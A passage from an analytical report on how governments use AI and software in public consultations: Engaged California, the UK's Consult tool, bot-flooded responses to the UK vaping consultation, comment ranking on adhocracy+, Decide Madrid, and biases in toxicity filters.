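But two months is a short time to choose a supplier, bring in philanthropic partners and get both a city and a county to take part, so the project had probably started earlier. ODI's later report attributes the city's use of Archistar to executive orders by Mayor Karen Bass, and the county's use to its own pilot. Residents voted for teams of staff who would give personal help with permits, a different solution to the same problem. The consultation therefore probably didn't cause the decision.

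A consultation can't have caused a decision made before it, but to show that it caused a later one, we would need to know what officials would have done if nobody had commented. Slow permits are an obvious problem when thousands of people need to rebuild at once, so officials would almost certainly have known about them without a consultation. Influence is easier to detect when residents persuade a government to drop a plan or do something it had not considered.

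The state could have let others check its claim by publishing its recovery plans before the consultation opened, then marking each change and the comments that prompted it. A dated memo or a contract that cited residents' comments would also be good evidence. Researchers could also compare Los Angeles with counties that had fires but held no consultation. If those counties adopted permit software just as quickly, the comments in Los Angeles probably made little difference.

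A consultation can still be useful when it only confirms what officials intended to do. They learn that residents share their priorities, and they may find it easier to get funding. But the state should then claim only that residents agreed with its aim, not that they shaped the decision.

Even if residents influenced the choice of Archistar, the software may not have helped them. Only 34 homes had been built in Pacific Palisades and Altadena 15 months after the fires, according to a POLITICO analysis in E&E News' *California leaders promised fire recovery in record time. LA isn't seeing it*. Rebuilding was slower than after two similar fires in Northern California. But the economic study covered by the Santa Monica Daily Press found that 26.7% of destroyed structures had rebuilding permits, on par with the fastest recoveries in the country, so permits may no longer be the main obstacle.

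### Carnegie's assessment of its own partner

The most detailed assessment of the project is *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (2025) by Weinberg, a nonresident scholar at the California programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He credits the consultation with reaching survivors quickly, keeping the discussion civil, and using AI to turn long comments into recommendations officials could use.

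Carnegie was a partner in the program, which the governor's office called a "deep collaboration" between California and Carnegie (California Governor's Office, *Sign ups soar as thousands join the conversation*, 2025). A friend at Carnegie recruited the Zócalo columnist as an adviser. Four days before the assessment appeared, Weinberg presented the program alongside ODI's director, Jeffery Marino, at an event listed in InnovateUS's *Building a Better Conversation* (2025). The essay mentions expert advisers but doesn't disclose Carnegie's partnership.

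Weinberg's praise therefore needs more support than he gives it. He contrasts the civil discussion with unmoderated social media but gives no figures for abusive posts or for how many the moderators removed. Survivors of the same disaster might also have been polite to each other without a pledge. He writes that residents' input "translates directly into coordinated action", which is hard to reconcile with an order on power lines that came months before the vote.

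Weinberg's criticisms are more convincing because Carnegie had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. He wanted future rounds to recruit a more representative group, using random selection where possible, translated materials, and help for people with poor internet access. He thought short written exchanges were reasonable for people who had just lost their homes, but insufficient for difficult trade-offs. He also asked for balanced background material, payments to participants, independent evaluation, and regular reports on what officials did with the results. The law had prevented the state from paying participants directly, so he suggested that outside partners could do it.

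### State employees and the limits of counting ideas

The second round began in 2025, before Weinberg published his assessment. It consulted state employees on how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments over ten weeks. Most participants were frontline staff below the managerial level. Participation was voluntary and unpaid.

According to *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) had planned to have an LLM extract the solutions from each comment, count them and publish the most popular. But employees wrote long answers with context, acronyms and several ideas, and ODI couldn't match the solutions well enough to count them. It sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead.

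This time, researchers read a random sample of comments and drew up the first categories before the AI labelled the rest of the comments. Data engineers compared the AI's labels with the researchers'. When the model couldn't categorize a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes. ODI improved the prompt and labelled the remaining problem cases by hand. It also kept a record of the prompts and model versions, which makes the analysis easier to audit.

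After the comments were sorted, the state still had no shared way to review more than 2,600 ideas, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects*, so a group of fellows had to design one. It would have been better to decide who would review the ideas, and how, before asking for them.

### The 2026 round and the new law

The third round was the first real test of whether the state would act on Weinberg's criticisms. From 7 May to 2 July 2026, any Californian could answer questions about how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do. The state then held live discussions in small groups, an improvement on the written exchanges of the first round. More than 2,700 people took part in the surveys and discussions.

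Recruitment also improved, at least in design. An ODI dashboard showed which regions and industries were missing from the responses, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. The state promised to choose a discussion group that reflected the California workforce (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). But people could use the questionnaire to volunteer for the discussions, so the group may still have been unusually interested in AI. The October announcement of the results doesn't break down who took part.

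The learning material included a glossary in Engaged California's *Participation* that plainly defined terms such as "automation" and "worker surveillance". Definitions help people follow a discussion, but they aren't a substitute for arguments for and against particular policies.

Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. According to the announcement, the recommendations would help guide policy and add to existing laws, but it included no example of a decision they had changed. Less than two months have passed since then, so it is too early to count this as a failure.

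On 19 September 2026, Newsom signed a law that makes the program permanent from January 2027. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), requires ODI to seek participants from all economic groups and to report how it found them. Outside organisations that fund the program can't choose topics or join the deliberation. The law doesn't require the state to pay participants, and most deliberations will depend on funding from the legislature or a state agency.

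The law's strongest provisions are on feedback. Each year, ODI must tell the legislature whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped with the problem. But agencies don't have to explain why they rejected a recommendation. ODI will also be reporting on its own program, so Weinberg's request for independent evaluation remains unmet.

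## Reading written responses in the United Kingdom: the Consult tool and the vaping consultation

The United Kingdom's Consult tool is designed to count how many answers mention each theme. This is simpler than counting the solutions in employees' comments, which California's staff gave up on because their LLM couldn't match them well enough. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team, built Consult because departments run about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) describe how the tool works and report its first trial on a live consultation. They work for i.AI, so the developers were testing their own product.

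### From free text to themes

Consult handles one question at a time. If a government asks who should be allowed to inject lip fillers, the software groups all the answers by topic and proposes themes such as "training", "insurance" and "age limits". Analysts who work by hand usually identify themes from a sample of the answers, so they can miss a point that appears only in the rest.

Policy staff then merge, split, rename or add themes. Next, an LLM reads each answer and assigns it to one or more themes. Staff see the answer beside a row of tick boxes and can correct the LLM's choices. The result is a count of answers for each theme. i.AI has published the code, which the French government did not promise to do after the Grand Débat.

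The trial used a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Four officials edited the themes, and six checked the LLM's choices on six questions.

The officials knew which decisions the analysis had to inform, so they split one theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each. Editing the themes was harder than they had expected. Every change went through an AI engineer and produced new versions of several documents, and the last round was as tiring as the first. Makinson and colleagues conclude that this way of working would not be sustainable for future consultations.

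### What the agreement score means

The evaluation's main result is an F1 score of 0.76. This is the measure that Ito's team used for its classifier in Nagoya, adapted here to answers that can have several themes. It combines precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

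Suppose someone writes "Only nurses should inject fillers, and every clinic should be insured", and the reviewer chooses "training" and "insurance". Consult's score depends on what it chose:

| Consult's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, insurance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, insurance, cost | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Training | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

i.AI calculated a score for each answer and averaged them. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. If those answers all scored 1, the other 40% averaged only about 0.4. Consult would get that score if it chose two themes, the reviewer chose three, and only one matched. The average therefore combines many perfect matches with a large minority of poor ones.

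People also disagree about themes. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers' choices of themes agreed with an F1 score of 0.81 and were identical 62% of the time. Makinson and colleagues conclude from this that Consult differed from the reviewers about as much as people differ from one another.

The trial can't establish this, because the reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own. A tired reviewer may accept a doubtful theme that is already ticked but would not have chosen it on a blank form. Consult's score of 0.76 is therefore probably higher than it would be against reviewers who had not seen its choices. The earlier evaluation also used a different consultation, whose themes may have been easier or harder to tell apart. i.AI planned to have two reviewers check each response in future trials, but they would need to work without seeing Consult's choices.

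### What Consult got wrong

Consult missed themes more often than it invented them. The reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. i.AI considers this unimportant for policy because the order of the themes hardly changed, but its own figures are less reassuring. On the second question, which the evaluation uses as its illustration, the corrections changed which theme came first:

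| Theme | Consult's count | Count after review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. Most of the others moved by one place or not at all, so the uncorrected list would have given an official a roughly accurate picture. The evaluation called the effect "negligible", which understates it if a minister is going to read that one reason was the most common.

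Consult was also poor at recognising that an answer didn't fit the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". In at least some of those cases, Consult had missed a reason that the respondent gave.

The reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for answers that were simply negative, so Consult wasn't wrong in all of these cases. When they looked again, they also found that the AI's first, longer list of themes had covered many of the answers, and they concluded that they should have changed the list less. The shortened list that people had approved seems to have caused some of the mistakes that human editing is supposed to catch.

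### How much time it saved

Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check an answer. The answers they checked in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most adults can read in about 12 seconds. Reviewers therefore had time to read the answers, but not to consider a list of 10 to 18 themes for long.

Officials said that Consult had saved them a lot of time. That is plausible, but nobody coded the same answers by hand for comparison, and the 23-second figure excludes the time spent on rounds of theme editing. The claim that analysis time halved in Cambridge also relies on the city council's own estimate. Analysis is only part of a consultation, so if it takes four weeks of a ten-week project, halving it shortens the project by a fifth.

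In a later trial in 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used Consult's underlying software on 800 responses to a call for evidence about digital inclusion. Staff identified the main themes faster and trusted the labels, but they still had to read every response to write the full report. A list of themes might show that 40 people mentioned library computers without showing what they wanted the department to do about them.

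### What the law requires

UK public bodies have no general duty to consult, but if they choose to, they must do it properly. The basic rules come from a 1985 High Court case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account. The Supreme Court endorsed these "Gunning principles" in 2014, in a case about council tax support in Haringey. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles* of 2018 add that departments should explain what responses they received and how these informed the policy.

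The fourth principle, which matters most for Consult, doesn't require a minister to read every response. Ministers relied on officials' summaries long before LLMs, and in 2005 the Court of Appeal considered one in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. Under the court's reasoning, ministers can leave the reading to officials, but a decision may be unlawful if the summary omits a fact that the minister had to consider.

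Those judgments concern summaries by people, so they apply to AI only by analogy. If the analogy holds, machine reading can satisfy the law as long as the decision-maker learns of the important points. The order of the themes is then a poor test of whether the tool is good enough. For instance, if one surgeon reported that a particular injection can cause blindness and Consult filed this under "safety concerns" with 300 other answers, the count would be correct but the minister might not learn about the blindness. Whether AI summaries keep points that few people make is therefore a legal question as well as a democratic one.

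When the UK government announced the trial's results, it promised that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses. That doesn't necessarily mean a person will read every answer. The Scottish reviewers wanted to check only some answers in future, once they trusted the tool more. If officials read a random tenth of the answers, there is a 90% chance nobody reads the surgeon's. They could reduce this risk by also reading every answer that Consult labels "Other" or "No Reason Given", and everything from people who say they have professional knowledge.

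### The vaping consultation

Consult was tested on the assumption that people had written the responses, but bots can submit them too. In 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) asked the public about proposals to gradually raise the age at which people can buy tobacco, make vapes less attractive to children, and issue fines for illegal sales. The UK government's official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), reports that DHSC received 118,756 responses between 12 October and 6 December. The department judged 90,835 of them (76%) to be the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

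Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the case using official reports and a freedom of information request. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), theirs is the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health. Almost all the bots targeted one question, whether to restrict disposable vapes. Removing them reversed the result:

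| Position on restricting disposable vapes | All responses | Bots removed |
|---|---|---|
| Support | About 18% | 79.6% |
| Oppose | 81.3% | 18% |

Maani and Gilmore calculated the 81.3%, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of their paper. The 18% support follows from the 81.3%. The 79.6% refers to restrictions of any kind, while 69% agreed that the restrictions should be a ban.

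Even without the bots, these percentages don't measure public opinion, because anyone could take part. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who responded but 26% of the population. The consultation was about youth vaping, but only 248 of the individuals who responded, less than 1%, were aged 13 to 17.

The UK government also used software to analyse part of the genuine responses. The form had 27 boxes for comments of up to 300 words. DHSC used topic modelling on individuals' comments, which groups texts that share characteristic words, so comments containing "litter", "battery" and "bin" might form one group. At least two officials then chose a theme for each group after looking at its words and some sample quotations. Staff identified the themes in the 896 organisations' responses by hand. This has a practical justification, since organisations often send longer and more technical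 responses, but it means that a school nurse writing as an individual could not count on a human reader, as a vape manufacturer could.

The government's reply was more explicit than those in Nagoya, Bowling Green or California. It set out the results question by question, followed by what the government intended to do, and gave reasons for rejecting some suggestions. For example, many respondents wanted shops to need a licence to sell vapes, but the government declined to require one because of the burden on businesses and local authorities.

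It's less clear that the responses changed anything. The government had published its plan a week before the consultation opened. On 7 November, a month before the consultation closed, the King's Speech announced legislation on most of the proposals. The law lets an authority consult on a plan it already prefers, as long as it is still willing to change its mind, but someone who responded in late November could reasonably have doubted that the government was.

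### How the department identified the bots

DHSC gave two kinds of evidence. First, the data didn't match the path a person would take through the form. The department hasn't published its exact checks. Hypothetically, a program that sent its answers straight to the server might have bypassed the form's pages and missed the question about links to the tobacco industry, which everyone had to answer. Second, many of the responses were duplicates and arrived rapidly from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

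The department wasn't entirely prepared for bots. Four days after the consultation opened, it added IP addresses to the personal data listed in its privacy notice, according to the change log on the consultation's web page (UK government, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping*, 2023). It may have noticed the bots by then, or it may just have been correcting an omission.

Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the classification themselves. DHSC refused their first request because of the cost, then released the answers but withheld technical and demographic data under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny reports that 90,833 of the 90,835 flagged responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions. The same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media.

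Such uniform answers suggest automation but don't prove it. A vape shop could ask its customers to open the form, tick three boxes and leave, which would produce the same data. In an Australian consultation on vaping, 26% of individual vapers' submissions contained text from an industry campaign's template, according to a study covered by Davey (2023) in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*. An official may give a copied argument little weight, but the person who sent it may still believe it. Only the timing, the IP addresses and the route through the form can distinguish such a campaign from a script, and DHSC withheld this evidence.

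If DHSC was wrong about only 1% of the flagged responses, it discarded genuine responses from about 900 people. That would be a serious failure towards them, but it wouldn't change the result. If everyone in the valid group answered the question, about 22,200 people supported restrictions and 5,000 opposed them. The opponents would draw level only if about 17,200 of the flagged responses, or 19%, were genuine. An error that large is very unlikely given the pattern DHSC described, so the majority is much more certain than the exact percentage.

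The department could have made its decision easier to check, without revealing anyone's identity, by publishing how many responses failed each test or by letting an independent statistician examine a random sample of the originals. Such checks matter because an authority that can remove three-quarters of the responses in private could also remove the ones it dislikes.

Accusations of fraud can also serve a political purpose. During a dispute over a European Commission consultation on nicotine taxes, a critic of the responses suggested that the Commission disregard the results. An opinion piece in The Critic reports that a harm reduction website analysed the responses with LLMs and found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. Supporters of vaping ran that analysis, and the lack of repetition doesn't rule out bots, because an LLM can write a thousand differently worded objections. But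 it would have been wrong to discard the whole consultation because its result was surprising.

### Scripts or generative AI

Maani and Gilmore don't identify who sent the responses or what technology they used. The description "AI bots" comes from the Guardian's coverage of their paper. The case is good evidence of automated interference, but not of generative AI. The flagged responses contained only ticked boxes and no free text, and a short script that repeatedly submits the same three answers could have produced them. Someone might have used an LLM to write the script, but nothing in the published evidence suggests it.

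The detection method relied on the bots being crude. An AI agent can now read each page of a form and answer in the normal order, so it would pass a check on the route through the survey. It could also fill in all 27 comment boxes as different people, such as a worried shopkeeper and a former smoker, and its operator could spread the responses over many connections and several weeks. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* alleges that something closer to this has already happened. The group campaigns against tobacco, so its allegation needs the same scrutiny as the denials from vaping supporters.

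Even accurate software for detecting AI-written text would not solve the problem. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* recommends letting people use AI to draft their contributions, partly because it may help those who would otherwise hold back. A carer who speaks little English might dictate her experience to a chatbot and submit the text it writes. If the department discarded everything the software flagged, it would lose her genuine response.

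### Identity checks and anonymous access

An authority can instead try to establish that a real person sent each response, however they wrote it. Stricter checks stop more bots but also exclude more people:

| Check | Effect on bots like those of 2023 | Real people it could exclude | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on responses per IP address | Would stop most | Pupils or care-home residents who share a connection | Bots spread over many connections |
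| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for software) | Would probably stop a simple script | People with poor sight or little computer experience | AI that can solve the puzzle |
| Code sent to an email address or phone | Would make 90,000 responses slow and costly | People without their own account or phone | Accounts bought in bulk |
| Proof of identity | Would stop nearly all | People without documents, or afraid to give their name | Real people recruited or paid to respond |

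Full anonymity has a drawback too. An Irish government department asked only residents of Ireland for their views, but a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry publicised the consultation abroad. The department had collected no identifying information, so it couldn't identify any response as fraudulent, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). Even passport checks wouldn't have solved the problem of the incentives in the headline, because real people responding for a reward would pass them.

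Maani and Gilmore recommend asking respondents about conflicts of interest as well as screening for bots. DHSC asked about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents disclosed one. The government summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding the policy, citing an international treaty that protects health policy from the industry's interests. DHSC didn't ask about links to vaping companies, which had more to lose than tobacco companies from restrictions on disposable vapes. Respondents can lie about such links, but doing so gives investigators a specific claim they can try to disprove.

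Requiring proof of identity would be excessive for most consultations. A cosmetic clinic worker who wants to report that her clinic reuses needles may write only if her employer can't find out. A better compromise is to offer an optional check, such as a code sent by post, and publish the results for verified and unverified respondents separately. If 80% of one group supports a ban and 80% of the other opposes it, the authority knows it has to investigate before quoting either figure.

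Officials can also consider the reasons given in anonymous responses without relying on how many people gave them. They can send an inspector to a clinic regardless of who reported it, but they can't check 90,000 anonymously ticked boxes in the same way. Consult makes this distinction easier to forget because it also counts how many responses give each reason. If a bot submitted 5,000 differently worded comments about smokers relapsing, the tool could sort them all correctly and still rank an invented public concern first.

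## Filtering and ranking comments: adhocracy+ and Decide Madrid

Consult sorts comments after a consultation has closed. While a discussion is still open, software can influence which comments people see as they decide what to write. If four hundred residents comment on the bus stop, few people will read every comment, so one at the bottom of the page may have little more effect than one that a filter has removed.

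In *Supporting Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested two features that direct attention to particular comments on adhocracy+, an open-source participation platform. One shows participants a comment with an opposing view and invites them to reply. The other scores every comment for quality, places as many as three of the best at the top of the page and highlights them in green.

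### How the software finds an opposing comment

When participants first log in, they choose whether they are for or against the proposal under discussion. A classifier labels each new comment the same way, and the software picks a random comment from the opposite side. The classifier uses BERT, an older language model that is much smaller than current LLMs. The team trained it on 48,600 German comments by candidates for political office in Switzerland, and on extra examples written by an LLM.

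The classifier labelled 74% of comments correctly on test data. That accuracy can still produce many bad recommendations when most participants agree. Suppose 80 of 100 comments support a proposal and 20 oppose it. If the classifier is 74% accurate on both sides, it would label about 15 of the opposing comments and 21 of the supporting ones as "against". A supporter who asked for an opposing view would then get one about 42% of the time, compared with 20% if the comment were chosen at random.

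The classifier also has no neutral category, so it has to assign a comment like "It depends who would lose the bus" to one side or the other.

### A quality score from twenty features

The second feature uses a score from an earlier paper by the same team. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, trained 20 small models to rate features of a comment from 0 to 3, such as whether it gives a reason, proposes a solution or is sarcastic. The software multiplies each rating $r_k$ by a weight $w_k$, adds up the results and converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 5:

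$$\text{AQuA} = 5 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k r_k + 1.67}{6.66}$$

The weights come from 1,742 comments. Trained coders rated each comment's features, and crowd workers judged whether the comment enriched the discussion. A feature's weight is the correlation between its ratings and the crowd workers' judgments. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, 0.40, followed by giving a reason, at 0.29. Sarcasm has the most negative weight, −0.15, and questions also count slightly against a comment, at −0.07.

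Here is how three comments about the bus stop would score if the models gave the listed features a 3 and everything else a 0:

| Comment | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the stop, because half the passengers use walking frames" | Relevance, factual claim, reason, solution | 3.68 |
| "Hm" | None | 1.25 |
| "Anna, how many people did you see using it?" | Question, reference to a user, reference to her comment | 0.94 |

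The question scores lower than a comment with no content, although it might be the most useful thing anyone could ask. The same problem appeared when the team scored real speeches from a European Deliberative Poll, where the three lowest-scoring speeches were all questions. One of them invited a participant who had wanted to speak earlier to speak now, as a good facilitator would.

Some of the weights are also based on little data. Referring to another user's personal characteristics has the third-largest weight (0.21, compared with less than 0.01 for expressions of respect) and can raise a comment's score by almost half a point. The team found this surprising, since theories of deliberation value engagement with people's arguments. But only one of the 178 comments rated for this feature contained such a reference, so the weight depends on how crowd workers judged a single comment.

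In *The Deliberative Deficit*, 1,320 discussions between LLMs averaged 2.94 on AQuA, and the human participants in the European poll averaged 2.98. This is another reason for caution, because average scores barely distinguish real discussions from simulated ones.

### The panel experiment

In July 2024, Behrendt and colleagues recruited 1,356 people in Germany through a market research company for a simulated citizens' assembly. Their average age was 52. They spent ten days in small groups discussing either whether to legalise active euthanasia or whether to restrict alcohol sales further.

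The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. The software recommended comments to two groups, choosing them by stance for one and at random for the other. For another two groups, it highlighted comments, choosing those with the highest scores for one and random ones for the other. The last group had neither feature. The random versions let the researchers separate the effect of the AI's choices from the effect of recommending or highlighting any comments at all.

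The table shows the average results. The last column shows the difference between the AI version and the group that had neither feature, in standard deviations calculated from the published figures.

| Feature | Measure | Neither feature | Random choice | AI's choice | Effect of AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended comment | Comments per person | 9.16 | 12.98 | 12.71 | 0.30 |
| | Satisfaction with discussion (1–7) | 5.63 | 5.89 | 5.98 | 0.26 |
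| | Perceived range of opinions (1–7) | 5.74 | 5.89 | 6.03 | 0.29 |
| | Perceived response to others (1–7) | 4.97 | 5.41 | 5.64 | 0.56 |
| Highlighted comments | Comments per person | 9.16 | 9.58 | 9.40 | 0.02 |
| | Satisfaction with discussion (1–7) | 5.63 | 5.63 | 5.71 | 0.05 |
| | Perceived civility (1–7) | 6.77 | 6.83 | 6.84 | 0.12 |
| | Perceived use of reasons (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.67 | 0.16 |

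Recommending a comment increased participation by three to four comments per person, but random recommendations worked just as well, so the increase probably came from the pop-up window that asked people to reply. The pop-up may also explain the largest effect in the table, because people who are repeatedly asked to answer others will notice more answers.

The AI may have slightly improved how people perceived the discussion. All three ratings were slightly higher with opposing comments than with random ones, but no difference was significant in the main analysis. Some differences in the AI's favour were significant under a less strict test. The researchers leave these for future work because they had not specified hypotheses in advance.

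Highlighting had no significant effect on activity, satisfaction, perceived civility or perceived use of reasons. Perceived civility had little room to improve, since participants without either feature already rated it 6.77 out of 7. The idea for highlighting came from The New York Times, where an observational study had linked editors' picks to better comments and more engagement. Writers may value recognition from an editor more than a green box added by a program.

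These results are all perceptions or counts. The researchers were still analysing the quality of the comments when they published, and gave no effect sizes for it. In their preliminary analysis, highlighting comments improved the discussions about euthanasia, but again it didn't seem to matter whether the comments were chosen by the AI or at random.

The experiment gives cities a good reason to invite people to reply to each other, but only a weak reason to use AI to choose the comments. A random draw costs almost nothing, is easy to explain, and can't be accused of favouring articulate residents. The quality score would always rank a resident who only asks questions lower.

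Participants also couldn't tell how much AI was involved. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with AI recommendations rated the AI's involvement at 4.33, those with random recommendations at 4.18, and those with neither feature at 3.80. Organisers who use AI to rank comments have to say so, because people won't work it out from the website.

### Searching 26,000 proposals in Madrid

Residents could use Decide Madrid, the city's participation website, to propose policies to the city council, but a proposal needed 27,000 votes of support to go further. More than 430,000 users had produced about 26,400 proposals, 125,000 comments and three million votes, but only two proposals had reached the threshold in recent years. Duplicate proposals may be one reason, because if fifty people separately propose better cycle lanes, their supporters can end up split between fifty pages.

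Arana-Catania, van Lier and colleagues (2021), in *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy*, built tools to help residents find each other's ideas. Their software identified 40 topics from words that tend to occur together, such as "pet", "owner" and "excrement". It described each proposal as a mixture of these topics, gave it five tags and listed the 50 proposals with the most similar mixtures.

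The software grouped users in the same way, after combining everything each person had written in public. It matched people by topic regardless of their opinions, so someone who wanted more parking could be grouped with someone who wanted to ban cars. The researchers considered this an advantage because it encourages debate. Matching by topic also meant the software didn't need anyone's private voting record.

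The team tested the tools on 14 volunteers at a cultural centre in Madrid. For the main comparison, each volunteer searched for four proposals similar to a given one, three times on the original website and three times on the new version, without knowing which was which. The team timed the searches, then asked the volunteers to rate how similar the results were and how easy the task was.

| Task | Average time | Similarity (1–5) | Ease (1–5) |
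|---|---|---|---|
| Find proposals with the original tags | 381 seconds | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Find proposals with the new tags | 225 seconds | 3.95 | 4.32 |
| Find proposals with the list of similar ones | 157 seconds | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Find people with similar interests | 202 seconds | 3.76 | 3.63 |

The new tags cut search time by 41%, and the list of similar proposals cut it by 59%. The search results were not significantly more similar in either case. The 59% figure is less certain because volunteers used the list in a separate task, and the researchers compared those times with the original times from the first task. The feature for finding similar people had no earlier version to compare it with, and volunteers found it harder to judge what made two people similar.

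The summaries did worst. Volunteers read the comments on five proposals, each of which had 10 to almost 1,000, then rated the relevance of the software's summaries at an average of 3.11 out of 5. They described some extracts as very well chosen and others as very poor, and said some sentences added no meaningful information.

This is understandable given the method. The software compared all the sentences in the comments and copied out those most similar to many others, without writing anything new, much as a search engine ranks pages higher when many other pages link to them. If 200 people write "I completely agree, this is very necessary", that sentence may well get into the summary. The one comment about walking frames probably won't, because it resembles nothing else. Arana-Catania and colleagues planned to try methods that generate new text, as LLMs now do.

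The experiment shows that better tags and lists can save people time, although its 14 volunteers, recruited through a cultural centre's website and social networks, may be more comfortable with computers than most residents. It doesn't test the project's main hypothesis, that more proposals would get enough votes. To test that, the researchers proposed giving the new version to a random half of the users on a live website. When they published, they were discussing a live trial with local authorities in the United Kingdom.

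### From a toxicity score to a removed post

Filters can remove a comment altogether, while ranking can only make it harder to find. Most automated filters first score each post for how likely it is to be abusive. The organiser sets a threshold, and the software flags every post above it. The system may then delete the post, hide it, or send it to a human moderator.

Liquid Democracy, the Berlin association behind adhocracy+, chose the last option for a prototype it developed with two partners between 2020 and 2023. The association's *KI-gestützte kollektiv-soziale Moderation von Online-Diskursen (KOSMO)* (2023) describes a dashboard on which AI flags uncivil comments, valuable comments and comments that make factual claims. A moderator can open the surrounding discussion before deciding whether to hide the comment, highlight it or reply to it. The dashboard also shows whether the AI or another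 participant flagged the comment. In a presentation on the project, Liquid Democracy states as a principle that AI should not make moderation decisions by itself.

Simple arithmetic supports that principle. Suppose a consultation receives 10,000 comments, of which 2% are abusive. The filter catches 90% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags only 5% of the others:

| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
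|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 comments the filter flags, 490 (73%) are acceptable. Acceptable comments outnumber abusive ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If the city deleted every flagged comment, it would remove almost three acceptable comments for every abusive one.

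Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more abuse through. A higher threshold might catch 70% of abusive comments and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. The filter would then flag 238 comments, 98 of them acceptable, and leave 60 abusive comments on the website instead of 20. A low threshold is reasonable if a person checks each flag, but much harder to justify if the software deletes posts automatically.

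At a minute per comment, checking 670 flags would take about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for reading all 10,000. The reviewers would need to avoid the problem in the Consult trial, where people saw the software's choice before making their own. They could do this by mixing some unflagged comments into the queue without marking which ones were flagged. This would also show how much abuse the filter was missing.

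Evidence on whether stricter filtering improves discussions is mixed. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner et al., 2025) describes a study in which users behaved better after software deleted rule-breaking comments, but not after it hid them. *Deliberative Kommentarqualität auf Social Media* (2025) examined 4,062 social media comments and found that a stricter AI word filter had no measurable influence on their quality. This isn't surprising, since removing insults doesn't improve people's arguments.

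Heavy moderation may also make people trust the process less. In an experiment in Singapore, participants on lightly moderated platforms considered the resulting policy more legitimate than participants on heavily moderated platforms did. They also considered other people's claims more valid (*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity*, 2019).

### Whose comments the filters get wrong

Filters wrongly flag some groups' comments more often than others'. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the evidence in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In one study, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Another found that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored playful insults between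 friends as hostile. A filter's overall error rate would not show such differences.

Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. When researchers told labelers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The filters also often misclassify harmless uses of slurs that a group has reclaimed. In a 2021 test, four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these uses correctly, though they classified ordinary swearing almost perfectly. A filter may therefore be more likely to flag a resident's comment about the history of queer rights in the city than one that says "That's a great fucking idea".

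Sabadin and colleagues also tested five openly available systems themselves in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are LLMs trained to detect harmful text. The test cases included harmful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart.

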